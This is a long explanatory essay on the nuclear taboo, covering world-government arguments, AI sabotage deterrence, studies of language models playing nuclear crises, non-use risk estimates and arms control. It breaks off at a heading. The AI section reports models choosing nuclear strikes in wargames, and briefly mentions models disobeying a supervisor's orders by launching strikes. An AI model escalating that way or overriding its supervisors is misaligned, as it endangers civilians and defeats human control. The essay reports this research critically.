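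The philosopher Nick Bostrom revived the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) by asking what would have happened if physics had been slightly different. Nuclear bombs need uranium or plutonium, which are hard to get, but Bostrom imagines that anyone could make one at home by running a current through metal between sheets of glass. No government could deter everybody, and a few people would destroy cities for reasons of their own. Bostrom thinks we may eventually invent something like this, because we keep inventing things without knowing how dangerous they will be and cannot reliably uninvent them.

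Bostrom distinguishes dangers from individuals, such as a home-made bomb, from dangers from powerful states, such as an invention that let one state safely destroy another's entire arsenal and so tempted both to strike first. Stopping states requires strong global governance. Stopping every individual would also require very thorough policing, which he illustrates with a device that everyone wears around the neck and that films them constantly. He doesn't recommend building the device, but he claims that if such a dangerous invention is coming, a world without these powers will almost certainly be devastated.

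The argument is weaker for nuclear weapons as they actually are, because non-use has lasted without such powers. His better point is that non-use depended partly on luck in the physics, which may not recur.

### Tyranny, capture and the war to create it

A world government strong enough to disarm nuclear-armed states could also do almost anything else. The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that totalitarian governments have tended to lose their grip partly because their subjects could see richer and freer countries next door, and sometimes escape to them. Under a world government, there would be no other countries to see or escape to. In 1795, Immanuel Kant worried that a single world monarchy would become a soulless despotism and then fall into anarchy.

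Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a nuclear war is 0.5% a year without a world government and 0.1% with one. Over a century, that is a 39% chance against about 10%. If the world government also had a 0.4% chance each year of becoming a tyranny that nobody could remove, or 33% over a century, that would cancel nearly all the gain unless tyranny is much less bad than nuclear war. Einstein's preference is reasonable if people can eventually overthrow a tyranny, but the comparison is much harder if they can't. Surveillance of the kind Bostrom describes would make overthrow harder, because it would also be very good at finding rebels.

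The five permanent members of the Security Council have captured it and use it to protect themselves and their allies. States would fight harder to control a stronger body because control would be worth more. Removing the veto would solve the problem for the majority but make it worse for a powerful minority that has nuclear weapons.

Creating the authority might also take a war. In the late 1940s Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, suggested that the United States threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control while only America had the bomb. Many people found the idea repugnant even then. Today it would mean threatening several nuclear-armed states at once, which would risk the catastrophe the authority was supposed to prevent.

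The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr made a different objection in his 1949 essay "The Illusion of World Government". He argued that governments can't create a community by force, because police can control lawbreakers only when most people already accept the law. A world authority would need the Americans and Soviets to trust each other first, and if they did, they would need it less. His argument goes too far, because central authority can also build trust, as it did in countries that began as collections of hostile provinces. But many of those countries were formed by conquest, and several fought civil wars afterwards.

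### Sabotage or agreement over advanced AI

The same dispute has started again over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of mental work. Some strategists expect AGI to give its owner a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate every other country. If they are right, a government has reason to stop its rivals from getting AGI first, and no authority can guarantee that the winner won't abuse that advantage.

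In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival making a bid for dominance through AI would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and in the last resort by bombing data centres. Neither side would make the attempt because each would expect this response. The threat is easier to believe than one of nuclear retaliation because carrying it out would benefit the state that made it.

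The resemblance to nuclear deterrence is otherwise loose. Nuclear retaliation punishes the use of a weapon, which everyone can see, while sabotage is meant to stop a rival from building something, and outsiders can't easily tell how close a laboratory is. Sabotaging an AI project is more like attacking Iran's enrichment plants, except that the United States and China can both reply with nuclear weapons. Engineers can also restore a damaged AI system from a copy, and secret sabotage doesn't deter a rival who doesn't notice it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list preventive war among the main dangers of an AI race, especially if rivals can't credibly promise not to use AGI for domination. They would accept some carefully designed deterrence but prefer cooperation.

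Their argument depends on what kind of game the rivals are playing. People who favour racing see a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this view with payoffs of 3 each if both hold back, 2 each if both race, and 4 for the racer and 0 for the other if only one races. They use these numbers only to rank the outcomes, but treating them as real payoffs shows how danger changes the game. Suppose that racing has a 40% chance of ending in a catastrophe worth 0 to the racer.

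| What one side does | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Races, with no danger to itself | 4 | 2 |
| Races, with a 40% chance of catastrophe | 2.4 | 1.2 |

With that danger, each side does best to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt once the chance of catastrophe is above 25%. At 40%, holding back is worthwhile for a government that is more than two-thirds sure its rival will do the same. Verification could provide that confidence without any punishment. But the governments must also agree that the danger is high. If one of them thinks the chance of catastrophe is 5%, it is still in a prisoner's dilemma, and repeated dealings can't sustain cooperation if winning the race would end the game.

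Agreements get stuck on verification. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, think enforceable AI agreements are politically impossible for now. The United States sees no reason to bind its own industry by treaty, and China can't accept outsiders examining the inner workings of its AI systems and how its companies train them. Inspectors might not need that access if they only counted specialised chips and measured data centres' electricity use. The test ban suggests that such partial monitoring can support considerable restraint, but also that disputes will be about whatever is too small to detect.

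Wilkinson and colleagues expect progress only after a crisis, as when the 1986 Chernobyl disaster led to international rules on nuclear safety. They want governments to draft treaties and agree on forbidden uses beforehand, because they find that reforms made in a crisis work best when institutions and experts are already in place. But a crisis isn't always enough. Hiroshima was an extremely severe shock, and it led to a detailed proposal, the Baruch Plan, within a year, yet the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on it. Agreement was easier after Chernobyl because unsafe reactors gave nobody a military advantage. An AI disaster that looked like an accident might lead to similar cooperation, while one that showed how powerful the technology was might make governments race harder.

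A more modest proposal is to have AI companies and governments file plans in advance for a set of possible emergencies. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that such arrangements can be better than no coordination, even without a strong institution. Companies might post a bond that they forfeit if they break their promises. A national regulator could collect that bond from a company, but nobody could collect one from the United States or China.

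## Do AI models that reason about nuclear crises share the norm?

Experiments with AI also provide evidence about nuclear restraint. Since 2024, researchers have put large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in charge of imaginary countries in a crisis and recorded their choices. These models learn by predicting text, including decades of writing about deterrence, Hiroshima and the nuclear taboo.

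When a president refrains from using nuclear weapons, historians struggle to tell whether the reason was conviction or fear of retaliation or disgrace. A language model faces neither retaliation nor disgrace, so its choices show how written arguments about nuclear weapons influence decisions without those pressures. If models refrain even when a strike would benefit their side, the arguments against nuclear use have some influence on their own. If they strike whenever it is to their advantage, knowing about the norm isn't enough, and human restraint probably depends a good deal on fear and other people's disapproval.

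The separation is imperfect. A model playing a leader can consider the retaliation the leader would suffer in the game. Companies also train their models further on human ratings that penalise harmful answers, which is roughly equivalent to censure.

### The first studies

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues had five models run invented countries that could trade, send messages, launch cyberattacks, invade or use nuclear weapons. All five escalated to some degree, often through arms races, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US–China crisis game that had no nuclear option, and found that the models could be more aggressive. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University, who worked on both studies,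 later said, "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation," according to The Decoder. Companies have since replaced the models in these studies, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2.

### Twenty-one simulated crises

The most detailed study is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed countries. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The countries loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more warheads, and the other a much larger army.

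In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 options, which Payne adapted from Herman Kahn's "escalation ladder". The options ran from complete surrender, through protests and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Each option had a score from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. The side that chose the higher rung usually gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game. To simulate accidents, nuclear-level actions had a 5% to 15% chance of going further than the model had chosen.

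At least one side launched a tactical nuclear strike, meaning one on a military target, in 20 of the 21 games (95%). At least one side threatened a strategic strike, meaning one on the enemy's cities, in 16 games (76%). The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Level (minimum score) | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
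| Tactical use (450) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic threat (850) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The 95% figure may slightly overstate how often nuclear weapons were used, because Payne counts every action scored at 450 or above, and two of the higher rungs are threats, not attacks. He notes that three times a side threatened a strategic strike before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Even if no attack followed in any of those games, there were attacks in at least 17 of the 21. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) gives the same percentage for signalling in its headline, because both sides also signalled in 95% of games.

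In their written reasoning, all three models treated the step from conventional to nuclear weapons as special, but as a way to apply pressure rather than as something forbidden. Claude's reasons were mostly about reputation, such as showing rivals that it would not accept a conventional defeat. Gemini wrote that seeming unpredictable was useful, and once threatened to destroy the other side's cities. GPT-5.2 kept its strikes to military targets and described them as limited, which is closer to the norm of protecting civilians than to the nuclear taboo. None of the models expressed horror at using nuclear weapons.

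Payne concludes that the models drew their main line between tactical use and all-out nuclear war, far higher than people have drawn it since 1945. All-out war happened three times. Gemini deliberately chose it once, in a scenario about an imminent enemy attack. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, and the accident rule raised it to all-out war.

GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight of those with one. The theory of repeated games predicts something similar, since a player has less reason to hold back when there is no next round. Payne can't be sure that the deadline was the cause, because the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, some about national survival.

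### Single questions

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gives a much more reassuring picture of nuclear use. Researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI published 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations, 76 of them about escalation. The scenarios used real countries and asked for a recommendation from a fixed list. For escalation, the options were no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers put every prompt to eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

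Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. They recommended threatening nuclear use far more often, at rates of 8% to 22% depending on the model. Jensen and colleagues consider this consistent with the taboo, but they worry that tools that suggest nuclear threats so readily could make them seem normal.

Part of the gap between this result and Payne's arises because he counted games instead of decisions. His games averaged about 16 turns. If a model used a nuclear weapon in 2% of its decisions, independently each time, it would use one at least once in 28% of 16-turn games. With two such players, at least one would do so in 48% of games. That is well short of Payne's 95%, but it shows that a low rate per decision can still be dangerous in a long crisis.

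The answers were also inconsistent. When the same escalation prompt was run five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases, and in 24% of cases they included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. A government that consulted a model once might get different advice if it asked again.

The models' recommendations also depended on the country they were advising. In otherwise identical situations, they chose a nuclear threat or strike in an average of 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Some of this variation may reflect real policy. A quarter of the China answers that the researchers examined closely mentioned the country's no-first-use pledge. Nuclear recommendations rose significantly for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points, when the prompt also said that the country's survival was at stake and raised the possibility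 of a strategic strike.

### A strike that nobody can punish

Retaliation was possible in Payne's games, so they can't separate the taboo from fear of retaliation as cleanly as a war against a defenceless country would. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on such a war. Each model advises Alpha, a nuclear power, in a contest with non-nuclear Beta for an imaginary resource. The first nine rounds are scripted, and the model chooses Alpha's last move. A nuclear launch destroys Beta and wins immediately. The prompt rules out retaliation, states that Alpha's leaders expect to win, and does not mention civilians or morality.

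In Becker's terms, the probability and size of the punishment are both zero, and only the gain varies. Alpha is losing badly in one scenario, tied in another and certain to win anyway in the third. Touchent ran each scenario 30 times per model in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. These are the launch rates for five of the models in English and Japanese.

| Model | Losing: English / Japanese | Tied: English / Japanese | Already winning: English / Japanese |
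|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% / 0% | 33% / 0% | 7% / 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

The other four models, Gemini Flash 3, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2, launched at least 79% of the time in English in every scenario, and their results in Japanese were similar. The third scenario is the most telling because a launch gained Alpha nothing it needed, so even a slight moral objection should have prevented one. GPT-5.2 launched every time in English, and its stated reason was that a launch removed any remaining uncertainty.

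Claude Opus 4.6 behaved more as if it had a conditional norm. In English, it never launched a nuclear strike when doing so was merely useful, but it launched one 90% of the time when nothing else could prevent defeat. Many Americans in the Iran surveys also accepted a nuclear strike when the gain was large enough.

Touchent found that the language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the question. He gave Claude Sonnet the winning scenario and told it to reason in either English or Japanese. With an English prompt, it launched 93% of the time when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt and English reasoning, it launched 80% of the time. Another Claude model, Opus 4.6, had translated the prompts, which might have affected the results. But translation can't explain the drop from 93% to 37%, because both rates came from the English prompt.

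When reasoning in Japanese, the Claude models often brought up the moral cost or the millions of lives at stake, which the prompt never mentioned. In some answers, they accepted defeat instead of launching. Even in English, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs where its reasoning used moral terms, compared with 11 of the 17 where it didn't. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on the victims, and notes that the language has a family of words for people and objects exposed to the bomb. But Hiroshima appeared only once in 8,646 pieces of reasoning, so this explanation remains a guess.

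If the explanation is right, the models have learned the norm, but it affects only some of their answers. English prompts about winning a strategic contest seem to bring out the vocabulary of strategists, in which an attack without retaliation has no downside for the attacker. This is modest evidence that reasoning only about what the attacker stands to lose doesn't produce the taboo.

### Do the games reward escalation?

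All three studies tested GPT-5.2. It reached tactical nuclear use in 64% of Payne's games, recommended nuclear use in under 2% of the benchmark's escalation answers, and launched in 93% to 100% of Touchent's runs, depending on the scenario and language. Since the model was the same, the set-up must explain much of the difference.

The rules of Payne's game rewarded escalation. A player gained territory by choosing a higher rung on the escalation ladder than its opponent, lost forces through fighting, and lost nothing for killing civilians. A threat against cities had its full effect on territory only after someone had used a nuclear weapon. In one scenario, the models read that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, the text mentioned the nuclear taboo only to add that all options must be considered. Payne finds it alarming that no model chose any of the ladder's eight concessions,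 but conceding usually meant losing territory.

He replies that the same instructions produced very different behaviour. The only game without tactical nuclear use, between two copies of GPT-5.2, lasted the full 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, so the rules did not make nuclear use inevitable. This is a fair point about differences between models, but it doesn't make the 95% figure an estimate of how often models would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis.

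Changing a game's rules can change how often models win by nuclear attack. *Age of LLM* (2026) tested some newer models, including GPT-5.5, GLM 5.1, Kimi K2.7 and Grok 4.3, in a strategy game where a nuclear attack is one way to win. All 18 matches under the early rules ended in a nuclear victory. After the designers made conquest by ordinary forces easier, 28 of 36 did. Conquest took about 12 turns, against 19 for a nuclear victory, but few models managed it, which suggests that the rules were not the only influence. None of these studies reports results for models released in autumn 2026.

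Two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, found something similar. League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) describes a simulated border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in which AI players could make any move they could describe. The players avoided war, even after the analysts gave Red extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear use followed. They ran each version only a few times and can't say whether the goal or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model to find out.

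*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) gives more weight to the training text as an explanation for the models' choices. Strategists have written far more about threats than about ending a war or accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private. A model trained on Eisenhower's public comparison of nuclear weapons to bullets, but on few of his generals' private objections, would learn a distorted picture of how governments decide. If so, the models' choices partly reflect statements that were meant to deter.

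In some games AI models also judge the outcome of each move. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that a model in this role could turn an ambiguous move into an escalation, and argues that nobody should base policy on such games without a safety case that others can check.

How a model plays a role may also be a poor guide to the advice it would give. Touchent used a board game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when he asked directly about launching a nuclear strike. People who would never support a real nuclear attack use nuclear weapons freely in computer games such as *Civilization*, and a model's choice in an openly fictional game may be equally weak evidence of what it would support in reality. But a refusal isn't good evidence of a norm either, since a company can train its model to avoid the subject.

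### Comparing models with people

None of the three main studies included human players, so they can't show that people would have done better. Pauly found officials reluctant to use nuclear weapons in 26 Cold War games, but the 1983 American wargame Proud Prophet ended in a nuclear exchange. According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), the result shocked the players and helped turn American policy away from the idea that nuclear escalation could be controlled.

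People also distinguish limited from all-out nuclear use, as American planners did when they developed smaller nuclear options during the Cold War. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, reports separate AI simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and aimed at military targets, and most often led to stalemate or bargaining. Tabletop exercises and ordinary political analysis led to similar conclusions.

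Models are sometimes the more restrained side. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a simulated Taiwan crisis in which people ran one American security council and AI ran another. The human council decided not to fight for two small islands held by Taiwan, but it sent escorts to run a Chinese blockade and called an attack on an American satellite an act of war. The Americans playing China apparently thought the AI council wanted to avoid confrontation, and moved more aggressively against it. In Payne's games without deadlines, rivals also exploited GPT-5.2's restraint, and it won none of them.

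### Keeping humans in control

Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France jointly committed to this in 2022, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision. Scale AI, which sells AI services to the US military, takes the same position in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026).

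These promises are as hard to verify as no-first-use pledges, because inspectors can't easily see what software a government uses in a crisis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nobody has a method for checking that a model's decisions won't lead to catastrophic escalation. It also describes a simulation in which models disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes.

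Governments also have a reason to break the promise, because an attacker may doubt that a human leader would retaliate. Payne cites an experiment by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they leave less to human choice. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to pass on a launch order if an attack had killed the country's leaders, though by most accounts a few officers in a bunker still had to act.

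A human can make the final decision and still depend on a machine's advice. Slovic and Lin warn that AI can amplify people's psychological blind spots and overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis (*AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, 2026). In the Iran surveys, the options people saw first swayed their answers. A model that drafts a president's list of options could have a similar effect.

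Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) points out that AI in early-warning systems could give leaders more time to decide, but could also report attacks that aren't happening. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov dismissed a false report of an attack partly because he distrusted the new system that produced it. An officer who had worked for years with a nearly always accurate system might find that harder.

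## How long can the record of non-use last?

Restraint that holds in any one year can still fail over many. Suppose that each year carries the same chance, p, that somebody uses a nuclear weapon in war. The chance of n years without use is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

| Yearly chance of use | Chance of 81 years without use | Chance of the next 100 without use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 61% |
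| 1% | 44% | 37% |
| 2% | 19% | 13% |
| 5% | 2% | Under 1% |

If the risk of nuclear use were 1% a year, the world would have been slightly more likely than not to see a nuclear weapon used by now. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, notes that even a very low yearly risk makes catastrophe nearly certain over enough years unless the risk falls. Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, a Harvard lecture, warns that even a yearly risk of one in a thousand adds up. At that rate, the chance of a thousand years without use is 37%.

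The trend matters more than the starting point. If the yearly risk of nuclear use starts at 1% and halves every 20 years, the yearly risks never add up to more than about 29 percentage points, and the chance that nuclear weapons are never used is about 75%. If the yearly risk starts at 0.5% but doubles every 40 years, the chance of getting through even one century without nuclear use is 26%.

Real risk is also concentrated in short periods. Scouras reports that President Kennedy put the chance of the Soviet Union going to war over Cuba in 1962 at between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put it at up to one in 100. The thirteen days of the crisis were as dangerous as 40 years at 1% a year if the chance of nuclear use was one in three, but only as dangerous as one such year if it was one in 100. Scouras thinks the evidence available today could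 support either estimate.

### Estimating the risk from the record

The simplest way to estimate p comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If an event has happened s times in n trials, and every value of p seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that it happens next time is

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

With no uses in 81 years, that is 1/83, or about 1.2% a year.

The result depends heavily on the starting assumption about the annual risk. Before any evidence, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of nuclear use in the first year, which few people would have believed. Another common starting assumption, which gives more weight to very low and very high risks, cuts the estimate of the current annual risk to 0.6%. The 81 years without nuclear use are good evidence only against large risks. If the risk had been 3.6% a year or more, the chance of such a record would have been at most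 5%. But the record is only about twice as likely at a risk of 0.1% a year as at 1%, and the long-run chance of nuclear use is very different at those two levels.

Laplace's rule also puts the chance of m more years without use at 82/(82 + m), which gives the record an even chance of lasting another 82 years and a 45% chance of lasting another hundred. A fixed annual risk of 1.2% would give only a 30% chance of lasting another hundred years. Laplace's rule gives a higher chance because each further year without use would be evidence that the risk was low all along. The chance still shrinks towards zero as m grows, because the estimated risk falls too slowly to make permanent non-use likely.

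This reasoning treats each year as another trial under the same conditions, but the conditions have changed. In 1950 the United States had a few hundred bombs and the Soviet Union had a handful, while in 2026 nine countries have about 12,000. The earlier record is therefore probably a poor guide to the risk today.

The record of non-use may also make the risk look lower than it was, because only survivors can compile it. If any nuclear use would have killed everyone, anyone alive to count the years would find no use, whether the yearly risk had been 0.1% or 5%. The count would then arguably be no evidence about the risk, though philosophers dispute this. The bias is small for the record of non-use as a whole, because a limited use, such as a US atomic strike on troops in Korea, would have left many people to record it. It is larger for the record of avoiding general war, which would have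 left far fewer people, although Scouras argues that even an all-out nuclear war would leave survivors to repopulate the earth.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasters can consider current politics as well as the record of non-use. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 specialists and 41 "superforecasters" (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting contests) how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least ten million people before 2045. The median specialist answered 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. A sample of the American public answered 10%.

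They also collected earlier surveys. The yearly rates below assume a constant risk.

| Who answered | Event | Median chance | Roughly per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 nuclear specialists, 1997 | Use in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.7% |
| 79 security experts, 2005 | A nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 12 specialists, 2022 | Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity by 2050 | 3.4% | 0.12% |
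| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 1.8% | 0.06% |
| 110 specialists, 2024 | Ten million deaths by 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | The same | 1% | 0.05% |

The rates are higher for milder events, as they should be, so the table isn't good evidence that experts have become less worried. To compare the 2024 answers with Laplace's rule, we would need to know how often a first use would grow into a catastrophe. If one in four did, the specialists' 5% would imply a risk of any use of about 1% a year, close to the 1.2% from Laplace's rule. The superforecasters' answer would imply 0.2% a year.

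Forecasters disagree far more than the medians suggest. Answers to the 2005 question ranged from 0 to 100%, according to Scouras. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes how eight forecasters with excellent records estimated in March 2022 the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear explosion over London in the following month. The highest estimate was about four million times the lowest. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that events soon settled, and nobody can score their forecasts of nuclear war.

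Discussion doesn't seem to close the gap. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), specialists and superforecasters argued for four months about threats to humanity, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group materially changed the other's mind. Most of the specialists in the 2024 survey lived in the United States, Western Europe or South Asia, and very few came from Eastern Europe, East Asia or the Middle East, where several of the most likely wars would start.

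*Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026), from the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, is the most recent survey to ask about nuclear use. It polled 447 strategists and foresight specialists from 72 countries in November and December 2025. Of these, 78% expected no state or terrorist group to use a nuclear weapon within ten years, up from 52% a year earlier. The share expecting Russia to use one fell from 26% to 15%. The only notable increase was for the United States, from 5% to 8%.

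These figures show what share of people predicted use, not how likely they thought it was. If all 447 had put the chance of use at 40%, none would have predicted it. The 26-point swing in one year is also hard to explain by events, because in 2025 India and Pakistan fought their worst clash in decades and the United States and Israel bombed Iran. Amy Woolf, a nuclear policy specialist, suggests in the survey's commentary that people had become less worried about Russia using nuclear weapons in Ukraine.

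Fear of war in general has risen. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026) reports that 76% of about 1,300 people surveyed by the United Nations between February and April 2026 expected a large-scale war to affect much of humanity within seven years. Experts may think that wars are becoming more likely while nuclear use is not, but the two surveys were taken under different conditions, as the Atlantic Council's came before New START expired and before the 2026 war with Iran.

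### Arsenals and treaties

New START, which capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year, but Donald Trump rejected the offer and asked for a new treaty, according to *The Unravelling of the Global Nuclear Order*, from IDSA, a defence research institute in New Delhi. A new treaty looks distant because the United States wants to include China, and Russia wants to include Britain and France.

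The treaty never forbade nuclear use, so its expiry affects the risk indirectly. Planners who can't count the other side's weapons tend to assume the worst, build more and keep more of them ready to launch. The number of large arsenals is also growing. IDSA estimates that China's arsenal has tripled from about 200 warheads in 2020. Equal numbers can satisfy two rivals, but if each of three rivals insists on as many warheads as the other two combined, no numbers above zero satisfy all three.

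In March 2026 France announced that seven European allies would host French aircraft on nuclear deterrence missions. It has also said that it will enlarge its arsenal. Russia has stationed short-range nuclear weapons in Belarus. These arrangements may make an attack on the host countries less likely, but they also put nuclear forces in more places where a conventional war could reach them.

The weapons are also becoming more precise. Tannenwald argued that making a nuclear weapon more ethical also makes it more usable (essay in Tannenwald and Acton, *Meeting the Challenges of the New Nuclear Age*, 2018). She recalled that Robert McNamara accepted in 1965 that very small nuclear weapons might be militarily useful, but still thought the United States should not buy them just to break down the distinction between nuclear and conventional war. Better sensors may also make hidden forces easier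 to find, adding to the temptation to strike first.

Diplomacy has done little to offset this. The Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed text. Its president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that an important reason for the failure was a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, which American diplomats insisted on and Iran refused. Russia had blocked the 2022 text over a Ukrainian nuclear power station, and the United States had blocked the 2015 text over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

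None of these three disputes was about whether nuclear war is acceptable. According to the United Nations record, the American delegate said he had been ready to accept the last draft, which kept the principle that a nuclear war must never be fought. But negotiators had already dropped or weakened many practical commitments to reach that draft. They removed a reference to keeping human control over nuclear weapons and softened the language on legally binding promises not to attack states without nuclear weapons. The treaty remains in force, and its next review conference will be in 2031.

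In December 2026, the parties to the ban treaty did agree on a declaration calling on every other state to join. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that they also agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. Agreement was easier because none of the parties had nuclear weapons to give up.

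### Do threats strengthen the norm or wear it down?

Russia has made nuclear threats since the first day of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. That September, Putin announced the annexation of four Ukrainian regions, said he would defend Russian territory by all available means, and added that he wasn't bluffing. According to Bunn, American agencies estimated a 50% chance that he would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea.

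Forecasters outside government were worried too. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a paper that considered whether war might delay AI, lists several estimates from that autumn. On 4 October, the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 16% chance that Russia would explode a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within twelve months. Six weeks later the company Good Judgment put it at 5%.

Russia didn't use a nuclear weapon when its army withdrew from the city of Kherson in November 2022, only weeks after Putin had declared the city Russian, or when Ukrainian troops invaded Russia's Kursk region in August 2024. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so on one reading the norm held under a severe test. This reading also explains why leaders make nuclear threats. Such threats get attention because people see nuclear use as extraordinary, whereas a threat to fire more artillery would get little attention.

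But Russia had other reasons to hold back. The United States had privately threatened severe consequences, China had publicly opposed nuclear use, and Ukrainian troops were too spread out to be good targets. Ukraine's offensive never reached Crimea, so nobody found out whether the 50% estimate was right.

On the other reading, each threat makes nuclear use a little more ordinary. IDSA argues that threats by several leaders are quickly eroding the taboo. The damage would be slow and hard to see until a crisis. A generation of officers and voters would grow up hearing nuclear use discussed as an option. By 1991 the burden of proof had moved to anyone who wanted to discuss using the weapons, and it would then move back.

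So far, there is little sign in behaviour or opinion that nuclear threats have weakened the norm of non-use. IDSA itself notes that the recent wars involving nuclear-armed states have all stayed conventional. Russian support for using nuclear weapons in Ukraine was lower in mid-2026 than in late 2024, after further threats. There is better evidence that repeated threats have lost credibility. In IDSA's account, India called Pakistan's nuclear bluff in 2025 by fighting anyway. Bunn describes that fighting as the first large-scale air combat, missile and drone strikes between nuclear-armed states.

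Threats can be dangerous when nobody believes them, even if the norm is as strong as ever. A government whose warnings no longer work may look for a more convincing one, such as moving warheads or testing a bomb. *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a 2022 forecasting project, put the chance of a Russian nuclear test that year at about 7%, higher than the chance of a nuclear explosion that killed anyone. Its forecasters thought a test could have some of the psychological effect of a deadly explosion with less risk of retaliation. A threatening government's rivals may also go further each time because nothing happened last time, and they can't know which threat is serious.

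### After a first use

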